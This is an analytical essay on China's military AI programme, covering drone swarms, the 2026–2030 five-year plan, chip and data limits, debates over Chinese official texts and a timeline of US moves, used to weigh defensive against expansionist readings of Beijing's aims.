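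The televised test with some 200 drones took place in January 2026, under a PLA institution. One soldier could not fly that many by hand, so software must have done most of the flying. That is real progress if the broadcast was accurate. The test does not show how the swarm would behave if an enemy jammed its signals or shot at it, and the war in Ukraine has shown that building autonomous drones is easier than using them in a contested area.

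Military Times quotes Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan, who thinks China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms. He also points to China's drone carriers, ships that launch unmanned aircraft, which are already in service. The carriers deserve more attention than the swarms because they can take drones hundreds of miles from home and outsiders can count them. Swarms launched from the Chinese mainland would be a cheap way to attack an approaching fleet, and swarms launched at sea could also put pressure on countries that don't threaten China's coast. The carriers therefore favour the expansionist reading somewhat more than the software does, though China would also have a reason to buy them if it expected American carriers to strike from long range.

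The navy is also adding an AI algorithm to the frigate *Qinzhou*, commissioned last year, to cover blind spots in its air defences. An official military website reported the upgrade in March and repeated state media's praise for the ship, but gave no test results. Shooting down incoming missiles looks like the most defensive job on the list, but a ship that can survive air attack can also stay longer in waters that others claim. The *Qinzhou* has held a combat drill in the South China Sea, where Beijing disputes waters with five other governments.

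The PLA is also starting to use Chinese language models. In the 2023 and 2024 notices, it asked for systems that would run models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and for a language model that would search the internet for early signs of an outbreak like COVID. PLA personnel already use AI to simulate battlefields and model how an enemy might behave, according to *The Decoder*. A language model can be used to summarise a weather report or an invasion plan, so the PLA's use of one is weak evidence about Chinese motives.

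### The official programme for 2026 to 2030

Beijing has now written this direction into its highest planning documents. The Party leadership's communiqué of October 2025 listed a "significant leap" in defence capability among China's aims for 2035. CNA's *China outlines priorities for next five-year plan* reports that this appears to be the first time defence has been one of those aims. The national legislature adopted the full plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, by Nishanth P for the defence publisher Janes, describes the plan's military priorities as AI, unmanned systems, networks and other new technologies.

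The defence chapter of the new five-year plan calls for China to build unmanned and intelligent forces faster, along with the means to counter those of other countries. It also calls for better use of military data, a stronger strategic deterrent and, eventually, an "intelligent military system". Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares the chapter with earlier plans and finds that the references to unmanned and intelligent warfare, data and the intelligent military system are new for a five-year plan under Xi. So is an improved "green channel", a quicker route for civilian technology into the armed forces.

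Tang also notes that Beijing keeps repeating many of the same goals. It has promoted civilian participation in defence work for years, yet the PLA's newspaper complained in 2019 that progress was slow or had stalled in some regions. Tang concludes that earlier reforms fell short, and that Xi is now attaching detailed regulations to his goals so that officers can't pretend to comply. If those regulations work, Tang expects the PLA's strength to grow faster than before.

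Xi repeated the aim on 30 July, when he led a study session of the Politburo. *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, reports that he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on networks "to gradually establish an intelligent military system". He named combat capability as the standard for judging modernisation and told the PLA to meet its 2027 goals. He also insisted on the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces and on closer supervision of major projects. "Gradually" is a cautious word, and it fits Tang's impression of slow progress.

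Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態* notes that Beijing has never officially defined intelligentized warfare. The Japanese magazine treats the definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the PLA's National Defence University, as representative. Li describes armies using intelligent weapons and matching tactics to fight a single war across land, sea, air, space, electronic signals, computer networks and the human mind. Without an official definition, officials have plenty of room to call a project intelligent. ABC Color's *China usará nuevas tecnologías para fomentar la educación sobre la defensa nacional* (2026) reports that even a plan for teaching the public about defence, which Beijing issued on 26 November, includes datasets, a foundation AI model for the field and a contest for unmanned systems. When the top leadership wants AI, departments find uses for it, so the number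 of Chinese AI projects is weak evidence of any particular war aim.

The ambition and the deadlines give some support to the expansionist reading, and the deterrent and the anti-drone measures give some to the defensive reading. Even the anti-drone measures are ambiguous, since a fleet attacking another country's coast would also need protection from drones. The think tank ICAS's report *China’s Fifteenth Five-Year Plan* finds that the proposal Beijing published last October focuses on deterrence and stability, and stresses that the proposal sets no timetable for Taiwan. That description is fair, but a government planning an attack would also leave out the date.

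### What holds the PLA back

A shortage of advanced chips is the most familiar constraint. The PLA has asked for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and DeepSeek used American hardware to train models that the PLA wants. According to a study by the Modern War Institute at West Point, cited in *Military Times*, the United States has more than 4,000 data centres and China some 400, and American export controls restrict Beijing's access to AI hardware. The number of data centres is a poor measure of computing power, however. The chip shortage probably matters most for large language models and much less for ship-recognition programs, which can be small enough to run on modest hardware.

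Data may be a bigger problem. Recognition models learn from labelled examples, and the PLA lacks many that it needs, such as classified images of foreign equipment and recordings of the signals that particular radars and weapons give off. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that the United States has collected operational data over decades of fighting abroad, and China has nothing similar. The PLA can simulate battles, but a model trained on simulations learns any mistakes their designers made about the enemy.

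Political control makes the data worse. Bresnick told *Military Times* that the government fears information AI might use or produce, because it could contradict Xi and the Party's ideals. Yi sees a related conflict between AI, which works best when junior commanders can act on its output, and PLA doctrine, which keeps decisions at the top.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published in the PLA's official newspaper from 2018 to mid-2026 for set phrases. The number of articles insisting that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, but more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim cautions that the newspaper prints only what the institution approves, so the counts show the PLA's official position but not what officers believe.

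UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи* summarises the argument that purges make honest reporting dangerous, so officers exaggerate how ready their units are, and the software learns from the exaggerations. The result would be a false picture that a machine appears to have confirmed. The American think tank FPRI (2025) similarly warned that filtered intelligence and heavy reliance on AI could lead Beijing to misjudge a war over Taiwan.

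None of these limits shows that China's aims are peaceful. A state planning conquest would also be short of chips and combat data, and might wait until it had more. Bad data could even make war more likely by causing a leader to believe his forces were ready when they were not.

### The PLA as insurance

Patrick Cronin and Pinshan Lai of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, accept that China is building a military that could fight very fast, but think its main aim is to avoid fighting the United States. In an article for The Diplomat, summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, they argue that AI mainly makes China harder to hurt, because it strengthens industry, helps supply chains withstand sanctions and gives Beijing more influence over global standards. They say a PLA that looks capable of winning quickly also discourages others from intervening. They call the PLA "strategic insurance",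 and think that as China grows richer and safer it has more to lose from a war.

The idea that China is buying military AI as insurance explains much that preparation for an imminent war does not. A state buying insurance would spread its money over many small trials, bring civilian companies into defence work and care about supply chains. It would also be in no great hurry, which fits the slow pace Tang describes.

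The weakness in this argument is that the insurance covers more than defence. *Hvylya* describes Beijing's incentive as protecting its long-term primacy, and primacy is more than keeping what China already has. Insurance can also make people bolder. Supply chains that survive sanctions would help China through a trade war that Washington started, but they would help it just as much if it were punished for attacking Taiwan. So Cronin and Lai make a good case that Beijing doesn't want a war with America, but a weaker case that it doesn't want anything the two countries might fight over.

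A policy of defending only China's present territory would spend mostly on coastal sensors, air defence, protected bases and counter-drone systems. The PLA is buying or planning all of these. Drone carriers, worldwide submarine tracking and a library of fakes in ten languages are harder to explain as defence of that territory. Beijing could still want them to keep American forces at a distance, and if so, the programmes should slow down when Washington pulls back.

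## Reading what Beijing says about its aims

The PLA's purchases are open to interpretation, so analysts also study how Chinese leaders explain them. Beijing has described its military aims in much the same terms for decades. Like a purchase, a statement helps reveal Beijing's motives only if a government with different motives would have been reluctant to make it.

### Active defence

China's official military strategy is "active defence". Mao Zedong set out the idea in 1936, when a stronger enemy was hunting his Red Army. He argued that a weak force should give way, wait for a good moment and counter-attack, rather than merely hold its ground. The People's Republic later summarised this as being defensive in strategy but offensive in operations and tactics. China promises not to start a war, but once at war, its forces may strike wherever that would help them win. In its defence white paper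 of July 2019, Beijing repeated the promise to strike only after an enemy has struck, and added that it would never seek hegemony or spheres of influence.

China's promise not to attack first depends on what it counts as an attack. In the 2005 English edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, PLA scholars distinguished a first shot in politics from a first shot in battle, and argued that if someone violates China's sovereignty or territory, China may fire first in battle. On that reasoning, a declaration of independence by Taiwan would count as the first attack, and Chinese missile strikes would be a response. Beijing still calls its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a "self-defensive counterattack".

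China's doctrine of active defence resembles NATO members' plans to hit enemy airfields and headquarters in a war they did not start. A Chinese government that wanted only safety would find the doctrine sensible, and one that wanted Taiwan could invade without abandoning it, so the doctrine does little to show whether China's aims are defensive or expansionist.

In its 2019 white paper, Beijing applied the doctrine to new technology mainly by describing China as behind. It wrote that armed forces were quickly adopting AI and other technologies, that intelligent warfare was approaching, and that the PLA lagged far behind the leading armed forces and risked a technological surprise. It also blamed Washington for intensifying competition among the major powers. Taken at face value, this account means China is adopting military AI to catch up.

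The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defence University, covers AI in more detail. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues that this edition made intelligentized warfare the PLA's main picture of future conflict, in which people and machines work together to decide faster than the enemy. The book calls for AI to speed up decisions at the top, not to give junior officers more freedom, and it requires Party control throughout. Mayer calls the book a roadmap, which is rather strong for a text that teaches officers how to think about war.

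Active defence is hard to reconcile with this kind of war, because the enemy's first strike may blind a force that waits for it. A commander who feared that would want to detect an attack earlier and earlier, and at some point would be tempted to act on a prediction that one was coming.

### How much weight each text can bear

Specialists rank Chinese texts by authority, meaning how firmly a text commits the leadership. Party congress reports, Central Committee decisions and Xi's speeches rank highest, followed closely by *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, and *Qiushi*, its magazine of theory and policy. *The Science of Military Strategy* ranks lower because it is a teaching text written by scholars, and the rules that bind PLA commanders are secret. Articles by individual academics rank lower still.

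The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the country's white papers, so they are reliable evidence of the official line. But they are written largely for foreigners. The State Council's *China and the World in the New Era* (2019) opens by saying that it aims to answer the world's questions about China. A defence white paper is therefore a good guide to what Beijing wants other governments to think, but not to what its leaders tell one another.

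Authoritative Chinese texts are not necessarily candid. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China Rises in an Unstable World* (2026) notes that censorship affects everything published in China, so nobody can fully establish how published views correspond to real thinking. Less official authors sometimes reveal more. The Stanford scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro gives an example in a review essay (2022, in *China's Grand Strategy*). Official statements present China's aircraft carriers as purely defensive and suited to rescue missions, but a strategist at the National Defence University wrote in 2012 about using them against "trouble-making countries". An expansionist government would have preferred that he not write this, so his remark is better evidence than the official statements, although it shows only what one strategist thought.

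### The case for taking Beijing at its word

In *What Does China Want?*, an article in International Security, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) make the fullest argument that China means what it says. They used computer-assisted text analysis on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi, concentrating on three phrases that bear on China's aims. "Struggle" (斗争) can sound like a call to confront foreigners, and "Rise of the East, decline of the West" (东升西降) like a forecast of Chinese supremacy. "No intention to replace the United States" (无意取代美国) is a plain denial.

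They found that the alarming phrases are less alarming in context. "Struggle" mostly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty, according to a review of the article on the Sinica podcast's website. In *What China Doesn't Want*, a shorter version for *Foreign Affairs*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reported that the phrase about East and West had appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. They think it describes a trend, not a goal, and note that Xi often follows it with the denial. In an internal speech in 2023, he used the phrase to praise China's domestic policies as a model of fast growth, but stressed that other countries could not import the model.

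Cooperation was the main theme of the 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States. A close reading of 290 speeches by Xi and the foreign ministers Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi found no stated wish for China to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

Kang and his co-authors conclude that China's aims are unambiguous, enduring and limited. The aims are unambiguous because Beijing keeps naming the same ones: its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign economic relations. They are enduring because most date back at least to the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912, and limited because they have not grown with China's power, even though its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

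This last argument rests on China's conduct as well as its words. The Qing empire at its height covered 13 million square kilometres and China today covers about 9.4 million, yet Beijing does not demand that Russia, Mongolia and the Central Asian states return most of the lost land. It gave North Korea more than 500 square kilometres in the 1960s and signed treaties fixing its borders with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. In the 1950s it removed two dashes from the line on its maps that marks its claims in the South China Sea.

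Kang and colleagues call China a status quo power, but they also write that its leaders would want Taiwan even if it had no military or economic value. China's claim to Taiwan is limited, but it is not purely defensive.

### The replies in International Security

The journal printed four letters, with a reply from Kang and his co-authors, in its summer 2026 issue as *Correspondence: The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (2026). The letters came from Rush Doshi of Georgetown University; Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, who wrote jointly; Jamie Gruffydd-Jones; and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University.

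Gruffydd-Jones welcomed the challenge to the consensus but argued that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and his co-authors had already acknowledged in their article that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but argued that the statements at least show what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answered that a government may want its people to believe something it does not believe itself.

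Ghiselli and Hall argued that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms that Beijing usually uses when it attacks Washington. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Stands Up* described a Chinese defence white paper from about twenty years ago that accused unnamed nations of seeking military superiority through high-tech weapons. Hass's *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus* quoted a December 2025 passage in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "a certain major power" of using might to wreck universal principles.

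Suppose Chinese leaders give 100 speeches about the United States, 60 friendly and 40 hostile, and name the country in 54 of the friendly speeches but only 10 of the hostile ones. A search for its name would return 64 speeches, 84 per cent of them friendly, although the true share is 60 per cent. The finding that cooperation dominates Xi's 176 speeches is open to this error. The close reading of 290 speeches is safer because it did not depend on a search for America's name. Its weakness is that the Party uses "hegemony" as a term of abuse for American conduct, so no Chinese leader would claim it as a goal, whatever China's motives.

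Doshi's letter also concerned method. Minran Liu of the University of Queensland writes in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants* that critics say Kang and his co-authors chose their evidence in a way that makes a lack of evidence for Chinese ambition look like evidence that China has none. The odds rule makes this complaint precise. If an ambitious China would avoid public talk of world leadership nine times out of ten, and a contented China would always avoid it, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. It would lower an analyst's estimate that China is ambitious from 50 per cent to about 47.

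The study's choice of three phrases also matters, because it left out one that Chinese officials often use. They describe national revival, to be completed by 2049, as advancing towards the centre of the world stage. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and explains Party language, calls this one of the rare statements of what a revived China would mean for everyone else. The phrase is vague enough to mean prestige, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that China's aims barely extend beyond its own region.

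The objection that matters most for military AI is about risk. Ghiselli and Hall wrote that even if China's goals have not changed, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown", and that the study neglected China's open clashes with its neighbours. In the earlier example, state A wanted state B's port just as much when it stayed at home as when it attacked, and only its prospects differed. If AI improves the PLA's chances in a war, China could become more dangerous without wanting anything new. Constant aims are therefore less reassuring than Kang and his co-authors suggest.

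In a January 2026 restatement of their case, *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, they acknowledged that China often bullies its neighbours and has aggressively built military outposts in the South China Sea. But they see these as historical disputes that do not threaten any country's existence, and think China is unlikely to rely mainly on its military to resolve them.

Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu doubts that the age of China's claims is a reason for calm. He argued in Asia Times that China's new claims are small, mostly in Bhutan, because its existing ones were already enormous. Under Xi, China has stepped up enforcement of its claims through bases on artificial islands, regular patrols near the Senkakus and more military pressure on Taiwan.

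Static claims are still the most useful evidence in the study. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent estimate that China's aims are open-ended expansion. She thinks an open-ended expansionist would have had a 50 per cent chance of avoiding large new claims while its economy grew fourteenfold, and a state with limited or defensive aims a 90 per cent chance. Her estimate for open-ended expansion then falls to 36 per cent. If Roy persuades her that the old claims would have kept an expansionist busy enough, she might raise the expansionist's chance of avoiding new claims to 70 per cent, and her estimate would fall only to 44 per cent.

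### The opposing case: *The Long Game*

Doshi, a scholar who went on to join President Biden's National Security Council, had already interpreted Chinese texts very differently in *The Long Game* (2021). In Mastro's summary, Doshi argues that China has tried since the end of the Cold War to displace the American-led order, first in Asia and then worldwide. He bases this on authoritative Party texts, China's national security institutions and behaviour that is otherwise puzzling. In his theory, a rising power's strategy depends on how far it trails the leading power and how threatened it feels.

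Chinese leaders began to fear the United States after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the Gulf War of 1991 and the Soviet collapse. Doshi calls their response "blunting". Chinese military writers of the time worried that the PLA looked much like the Iraqi forces the Americans had just defeated, and they urged investment in missiles, submarines and mines that would keep American forces away. China joined regional organisations partly to gain a veto over American-led coalitions there.

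After the financial crisis of 2008, Chinese leaders concluded that the gap was closing fast and turned to "building". China bought aircraft carriers and large surface ships, set up facilities overseas, and founded institutions such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. CSIS, the Washington think tank, describes a surge in Chinese articles after the crisis about American decay and the superiority of China's system, which fits this timing. Doshi thinks a third strategy, global expansion, began around 2017.

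Much of his case depends on Deng Xiaoping's instruction to hide China's capabilities and bide its time. Deng and his successors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each indicated that the policy depended on their assessment of American power, which implied that it would change when that power declined. These statements are better evidence than a white paper, because a Chinese government trying to reassure other countries would not have advertised the condition. But a frightened government might also keep quiet while weak and speak up once it could defend itself.

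Mastro accepts much of Doshi's account of the years before 2016 but thinks the evidence for a global plan is debatable. She objects that he never shows Chinese leaders intended the whole sequence from the start. In her reading, their promise to reconsider when American power changed did not commit them to building a rival order. China wanted enough power to decide later how to use it, and worked out its course as it went, which Deng called feeling for the stones to cross the river.

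The stages also overlap. China helped found the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, in 2001 and a forum with African states in 2000, during what should have been the blunting period. The missiles, submarines and mines that Doshi chooses as examples fit his account of that period, but between 2000 and 2010 China's destroyer fleet grew and its submarine fleet shrank. Mastro also points out that China has sought greater control within the United Nations instead of building a separate institution.

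Even if Doshi is right about everything up to 2008, his account of that period fits the defensive reading well. In his own theory, blunting begins when a state feels more threatened, and it relies mainly on weapons that keep a stronger navy away. His case for the expansionist reading therefore rests on what came later. Aircraft carriers are better evidence here than slogans, and Mastro agrees with Doshi that a Chinese carrier would do little to deter the United States.

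### Control without conquest

Kang and his co-authors looked mainly for aims of conquest and hegemony and did not find them. But the expansionist reading also covers control over other people's choices, and China's record on that is less reassuring. Ryan Hass, an American China specialist, agrees that Beijing does not want a fight for supremacy or the burdens of sole leadership. But he finds that it wants other countries to accept its territorial claims, or at least not challenge them, and to give up security blocs, particularly among liberal democracies. Beijing punishes countries that resist. During a dispute with Tokyo this year, it combined military pressure with detentions of Japanese businesspeople and limits on exports of critical minerals.

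Roy thinks this is the real danger for most of the region, and calls it Finlandization, after Finland's deference to Moscow in the Cold War. A neighbour keeps its territory and formal independence, but Beijing gains a veto over its policies. Friedman (2026), in *How Far Do Beijing's Ambitions Reach?*, likewise describes a China that wants to be first among equals, with priority influence but without the full responsibilities of leadership. That ambition would be modest by the standard of past empires, but it would still go beyond what China needs for its own safety.

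On the defensive reading, Beijing opposes alliances because it expects their members to help attack or contain it. The quarrel with Japan fits this reading. It would count against the reading if Beijing still demanded deference from a neighbour that had no American bases and no territorial dispute with China. Kang and his co-authors say that Chinese coercion often follows events that Beijing sees as direct threats to its core interests. Roy gives counter-examples from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Chinese diplomats demanded public praise in return for medical supplies and Beijing restricted trade with Australia to punish Canberra for requesting an investigation into the pandemic. Pride and domestic prestige may explain these cases better than either defence or expansion.

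### What an expansionist government would say at home

Expansionist governments seldom say that they are expansionist. One reader of Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post that defends the study, commented that aggressive powers usually talk beforehand about reuniting their people and recovering lost land, and that Japan presented its empire as resistance to Western imperialism. An expansionist China would therefore probably speak at home of national rejuvenation, foreign humiliation and stolen territory, as China does now. So would a China that wanted only Taiwan, and a China acting out of fear would add foreign plots against the Party. These themes are common in Chinese schoolbooks, but because all three motives would produce them, they don't show which one China has.

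The 12,000 articles in the study are not independent evidence, because they all came from one propaganda system, which repeats a line once the leadership has chosen it. The line also changes for tactical reasons. Hass reports that references to American decline in official news outlets have fallen steeply, and suspects that Beijing is avoiding a quarrel with President Trump. If he is right, a count made this year would make China look humbler even though its leaders had become more confident.

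*Pekingnology* argues that Western analysts believe Beijing's hostile statements and dismiss its peaceful ones. This is partly fair, and Liu is right to ask the sceptics what evidence would change their minds. But threats are easier to believe than assurances, as Yoder argued, which is a reason to treat the two differently.

A text written by people with nothing to gain from foreign opinion would be much more revealing, such as a secret speech about what China should do with Taiwan's ports after taking the island, or an internal study of which concessions would let the PLA cut its landing forces. Public slogans are occasionally almost as revealing. Xin Xiangyang, a Marxist theorist, wrote that judging the rise of the East correctly will "profoundly influence" the making of China's international strategy (Xin, in *Chinese Modernization and the "Rise of the East and Decline of the West"*).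 That weakens the argument that "rise of the East and decline of the West" merely describes a trend, but it doesn't reveal what the strategy is for.

### Whether repeating a peaceful aim binds Beijing

Pekingnology makes a more interesting argument, that Beijing's claims to be peaceful can constrain its leaders even if the claims are insincere. Beijing teaches this peaceful identity in schools, on the evening news and in Party training. Once 1.4 billion people have absorbed it, the argument goes, leaders would suffer politically for visibly contradicting it.

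Chinese leaders do worry about public opinion, so contradicting themselves probably does them some harm. But Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, and censors can hide much of a contradiction. Yoder's point that leaders rarely suffer for breaking a promise of restraint towards a rival also applies here.

A government's talk of peace can constrain it without preventing war. In November 1938 Adolf Hitler told German newspaper editors in a secret speech that he had been forced to talk of peace for years while he rearmed, and that some Germans might now believe he wanted peace at any price. He ordered the editors to prepare the public for the use of force. The propaganda had evidently hindered him, yet Germany invaded Poland less than ten months later.

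Beijing's peaceful message also leaves room for a war over Taiwan, the conflict that matters most. Chinese schools teach that Taiwan is part of China, so Beijing could present an invasion as the recovery of its own territory and invoke active defence to claim that someone else had started the war. Repeated promises of reunification may also make it harder for leaders to hold back, because a leader who visibly gave up the goal would break a promise to the whole country that many citizens care about.

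The argument is most persuasive for places that China does not claim, such as Luzon, the main island of the Philippines. Before fighting a war there, Beijing would have to explain to its own people why the island was China's concern. Textbooks, maps and *People's Daily* would probably change before an invasion, and foreigners could see the changes.

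## Checking for other causes: American moves and domestic needs

Chinese officials present much of their military build-up as a response to the United States. It is easy to check whether the American moves came first, as that explanation requires. It is harder to show that China would have built something different without them. The build-up may also have domestic causes, such as inexperienced officers, the Party's distrust of its generals, and an industrial policy that pushes civilian technology into the armed forces.

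### American moves and Chinese steps

| Event | Chinese step that followed | Gap | Reason to doubt that the event started it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, January–February 1991 | New strategy for "high-technology" local wars, January 1993 | Almost two years | The PLA had turned to planning for local wars in 1988 |
| Taiwan crisis, July 1995–March 1996 | Plan to invest heavily in conventional missiles, by January 1996 | About six months | The plan came before Washington sent two carrier groups in March 1996 |
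| Belgrade embassy bombing, May 1999 | Turn to cyberattack, anti-satellite weapons and precise missiles | The search began quickly; the weapons took years | The PLA was already studying the Kosovo war |
| Third Offset, November 2014 | Xi's call to speed up intelligentization, October 2017 | Almost three years | State-funded AI research dates from the late 1980s |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | National AI plan, July 2017 | 16 months | As above |
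| American chip controls, October 2022 | Harder push for home-made technology | No clear starting point | Beijing had named foreign dependence as a problem by 2015 |
| Replicator, August 2023 | Hard to tie to any particular decision | – | A Chinese state company had flown a swarm of 200 drones by May 2018 |
| Iran war, 2026 | Too early to tell | – | Beijing published its proposal for 2026–2030 in October 2025 |
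| American chip rule, November 2026 | Too early to tell | – | – |

The Gulf War greatly changed Chinese planning. In the South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a ‘wake-up’ call*, the retired PLA colonel Yue Gang recalled that American weapons shocked the Chinese leadership in 1991. The Central Military Commission ordered a study within days of the war's end, and senior officers concluded that China was badly unprepared for such a war. The new strategy took almost two years, partly because the Party's leaders were divided after the Tiananmen protests. When the leaders adopted it, they thought their region was safer than it had ever been. The PLA was reacting to a change in how wars are fought and had no particular reason to expect an attack.

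Historians can trace who ordered what after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo. Washington called the bombing a mistake. Cunningham explains in *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* that Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, concluded that China had too few ways to put pressure on the United States and told the PLA to find some urgently. Small groups of officers studied the war and recommended cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles. Their superiors had ruled out threats of nuclear first use as not credible, and thought that building a winning conventional force would take too long. Jiang had no strong views about which weapons to buy and approved what the PLA proposed.

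The embassy bombing explains the urgency of change in the PLA better than its direction. The South China Morning Post's 1999 article *Nato's war speeds PLA's pace of change* described PLA command centres and think tanks analysing the air war in detail before the bombs hit the embassy. Dreyer, a political scientist at the University of Miami, found that different groups within the PLA drew different lessons from Kosovo.

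Cunningham does not think AI follows the same pattern. She argues that Chinese leaders search urgently for new means of pressure only after a crisis shows that they lack them, and otherwise carry out existing plans. The likeliest recent crisis of this kind was US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, but Cunningham says the available sources cannot confirm that Chinese leaders saw it that way. AI is also too general a technology to serve as a threat in itself. She expects it to improve the weapons China already has. If it gave the PLA a large enough advantage in conventional war, Beijing might come to rely on winning outright.

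Two American events bear most directly on AI. In 2014 the Pentagon launched the Third Offset, an effort to regain a military lead through learning systems, autonomous weapons, and people and machines working together. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, wrote in a Hoover Institution paper that PLA strategists followed it closely from the start and that it intensified their own search for new technology. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) reports that the PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and that its thinkers concluded that a machine able to plan moves in Go might one day help to plan battles. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which fighting becomes too fast for human minds to follow.

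AlphaGo is an awkward example for the argument that China was reacting to American moves, because it alarmed Beijing about falling behind but was a commercial research project that threatened nobody. Chinese work on AI also began before AlphaGo and the Third Offset, as the state had funded early research under the 863 Plan since the late 1980s. The two probably persuaded leaders to spend more on AI and to treat it as the next stage of modernisation.

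In October 2022, five years after Xi called for faster intelligentization, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Zenobia Chan (2026), in *The Defensive Aggressor*, argues that Beijing regards its push for home-made technology as largely defensive, and that the controls strengthened its existing worry about depending on foreign technology. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, had already identified that dependence as a major problem. Chan is one of Kang's co-authors, so her reading is not independent of theirs, but the dates support her on this point. The controls probably changed where the PLA hopes to get its chips more than what it wants them for.

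Replicator was a Pentagon plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and American officials said they wanted to offset China's greater numbers. It cannot have prompted Chinese interest in swarms, because the state company CETC had tested swarms of 67, 119 and then 200 drones by 2018, before Replicator began. This year's Iran war is too recent to explain plans Beijing had already made, and so is the American chip rule that took effect on 19 November, which covers data centres supplying computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese analysts do study recent wars for lessons about AI. Yuan finds in *China and AI-Military Integration* that they see the technology as a chance to "overtake on a curve", meaning to pass the leader while military technology is changing.

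### Why the order of events cannot settle motive

China and the United States can each truthfully claim to be reacting to the other's latest step. China appears to be the one reacting if the account begins in 2014, when the Pentagon launched the Third Offset. But the Pentagon was itself responding to the better missiles, sensors and networks that China and Russia were building. The United States reacted again after Beijing published its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kania reports that American concern about China's progress influenced calls for a national strategy, and Washington launched its own AI initiative in February 2019.

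Evidence that China reacted to American moves also does not show that it was acting defensively. The Arms Control Association's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a review of Cunningham's book, treats the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96 as a turning point in Chinese arming. American carriers sailed to the area because China was trying to coerce Taiwan, and Beijing then looked for ways to stop the United States from doing this again. Either a government that felt threatened by the carriers or one that wanted the island and had just seen the United States stand in its way would have done this. Because a reaction is likely under both readings, the odds rule implies that it barely changes an analyst's estimate.

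Studying a rival's wars is uninformative for the same reason, since every competent general staff studied the Gulf War, including those of countries with no territorial claims. Whether China seeks parity or superiority is more useful evidence. In a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Kania wrote that the PLA was trying to overtake the United States in military AI and would not be satisfied with catching up. A professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote last year of creating "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". That goal is somewhat more likely if China is expansionist, because a state that wants only to deter an attack can often stop at parity. But the Third Offset also sought superiority, and Washington described its purpose as deterrence.

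China's behaviour when outside pressure eases would be better evidence of its aims. Under its 1993 strategy, the PLA went ahead with high-technology modernisation while its leaders felt relatively safe, though preventing Taiwan's independence was already their main military concern. This was one decision by a much poorer China more than thirty years ago, so it only slightly supports the view that modernisation continues without outside pressure. It is weaker evidence of plans for conquest, since a country can want a modern army for its own sake.

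### The fear of losing the nuclear deterrent

Beijing's fear that American software could find its hidden missile launchers would justify a large defensive programme. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having enough missiles left after an enemy's attack to strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. China has protected this capability partly by keeping missiles on trucks, which can move and hide, and software that finds them would weaken that protection.

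An invented example shows why Chinese strategists worry about American sensors and missile defence together. Suppose China has 50 launchers dispersed across the countryside, and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of finding each one and an 80 per cent chance of destroying any it finds. Each launcher then has a 48 per cent chance of being destroyed, so about 26 survive. If AI raises the chance of finding a launcher to 95 per cent, only about 12 survive. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the attacker's defences can stop ten, AI cuts the number that get through from 16 to 2.

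CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* uses a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to simulate an American first strike on China's nuclear forces. The results suggest that China's margin for surviving one is already thin. None of its missile silos would survive a strike today. In the 2030s, at most 22 mobile launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them, even if China's forces were on high alert. Those warheads could still devastate American cities, but some advocates of missile defence hope to intercept about that many. Recent wars have also made attacks on missile launchers look more feasible. Israel said it destroyed about 120 Iranian launchers in June 2025, a third of Iran's force.

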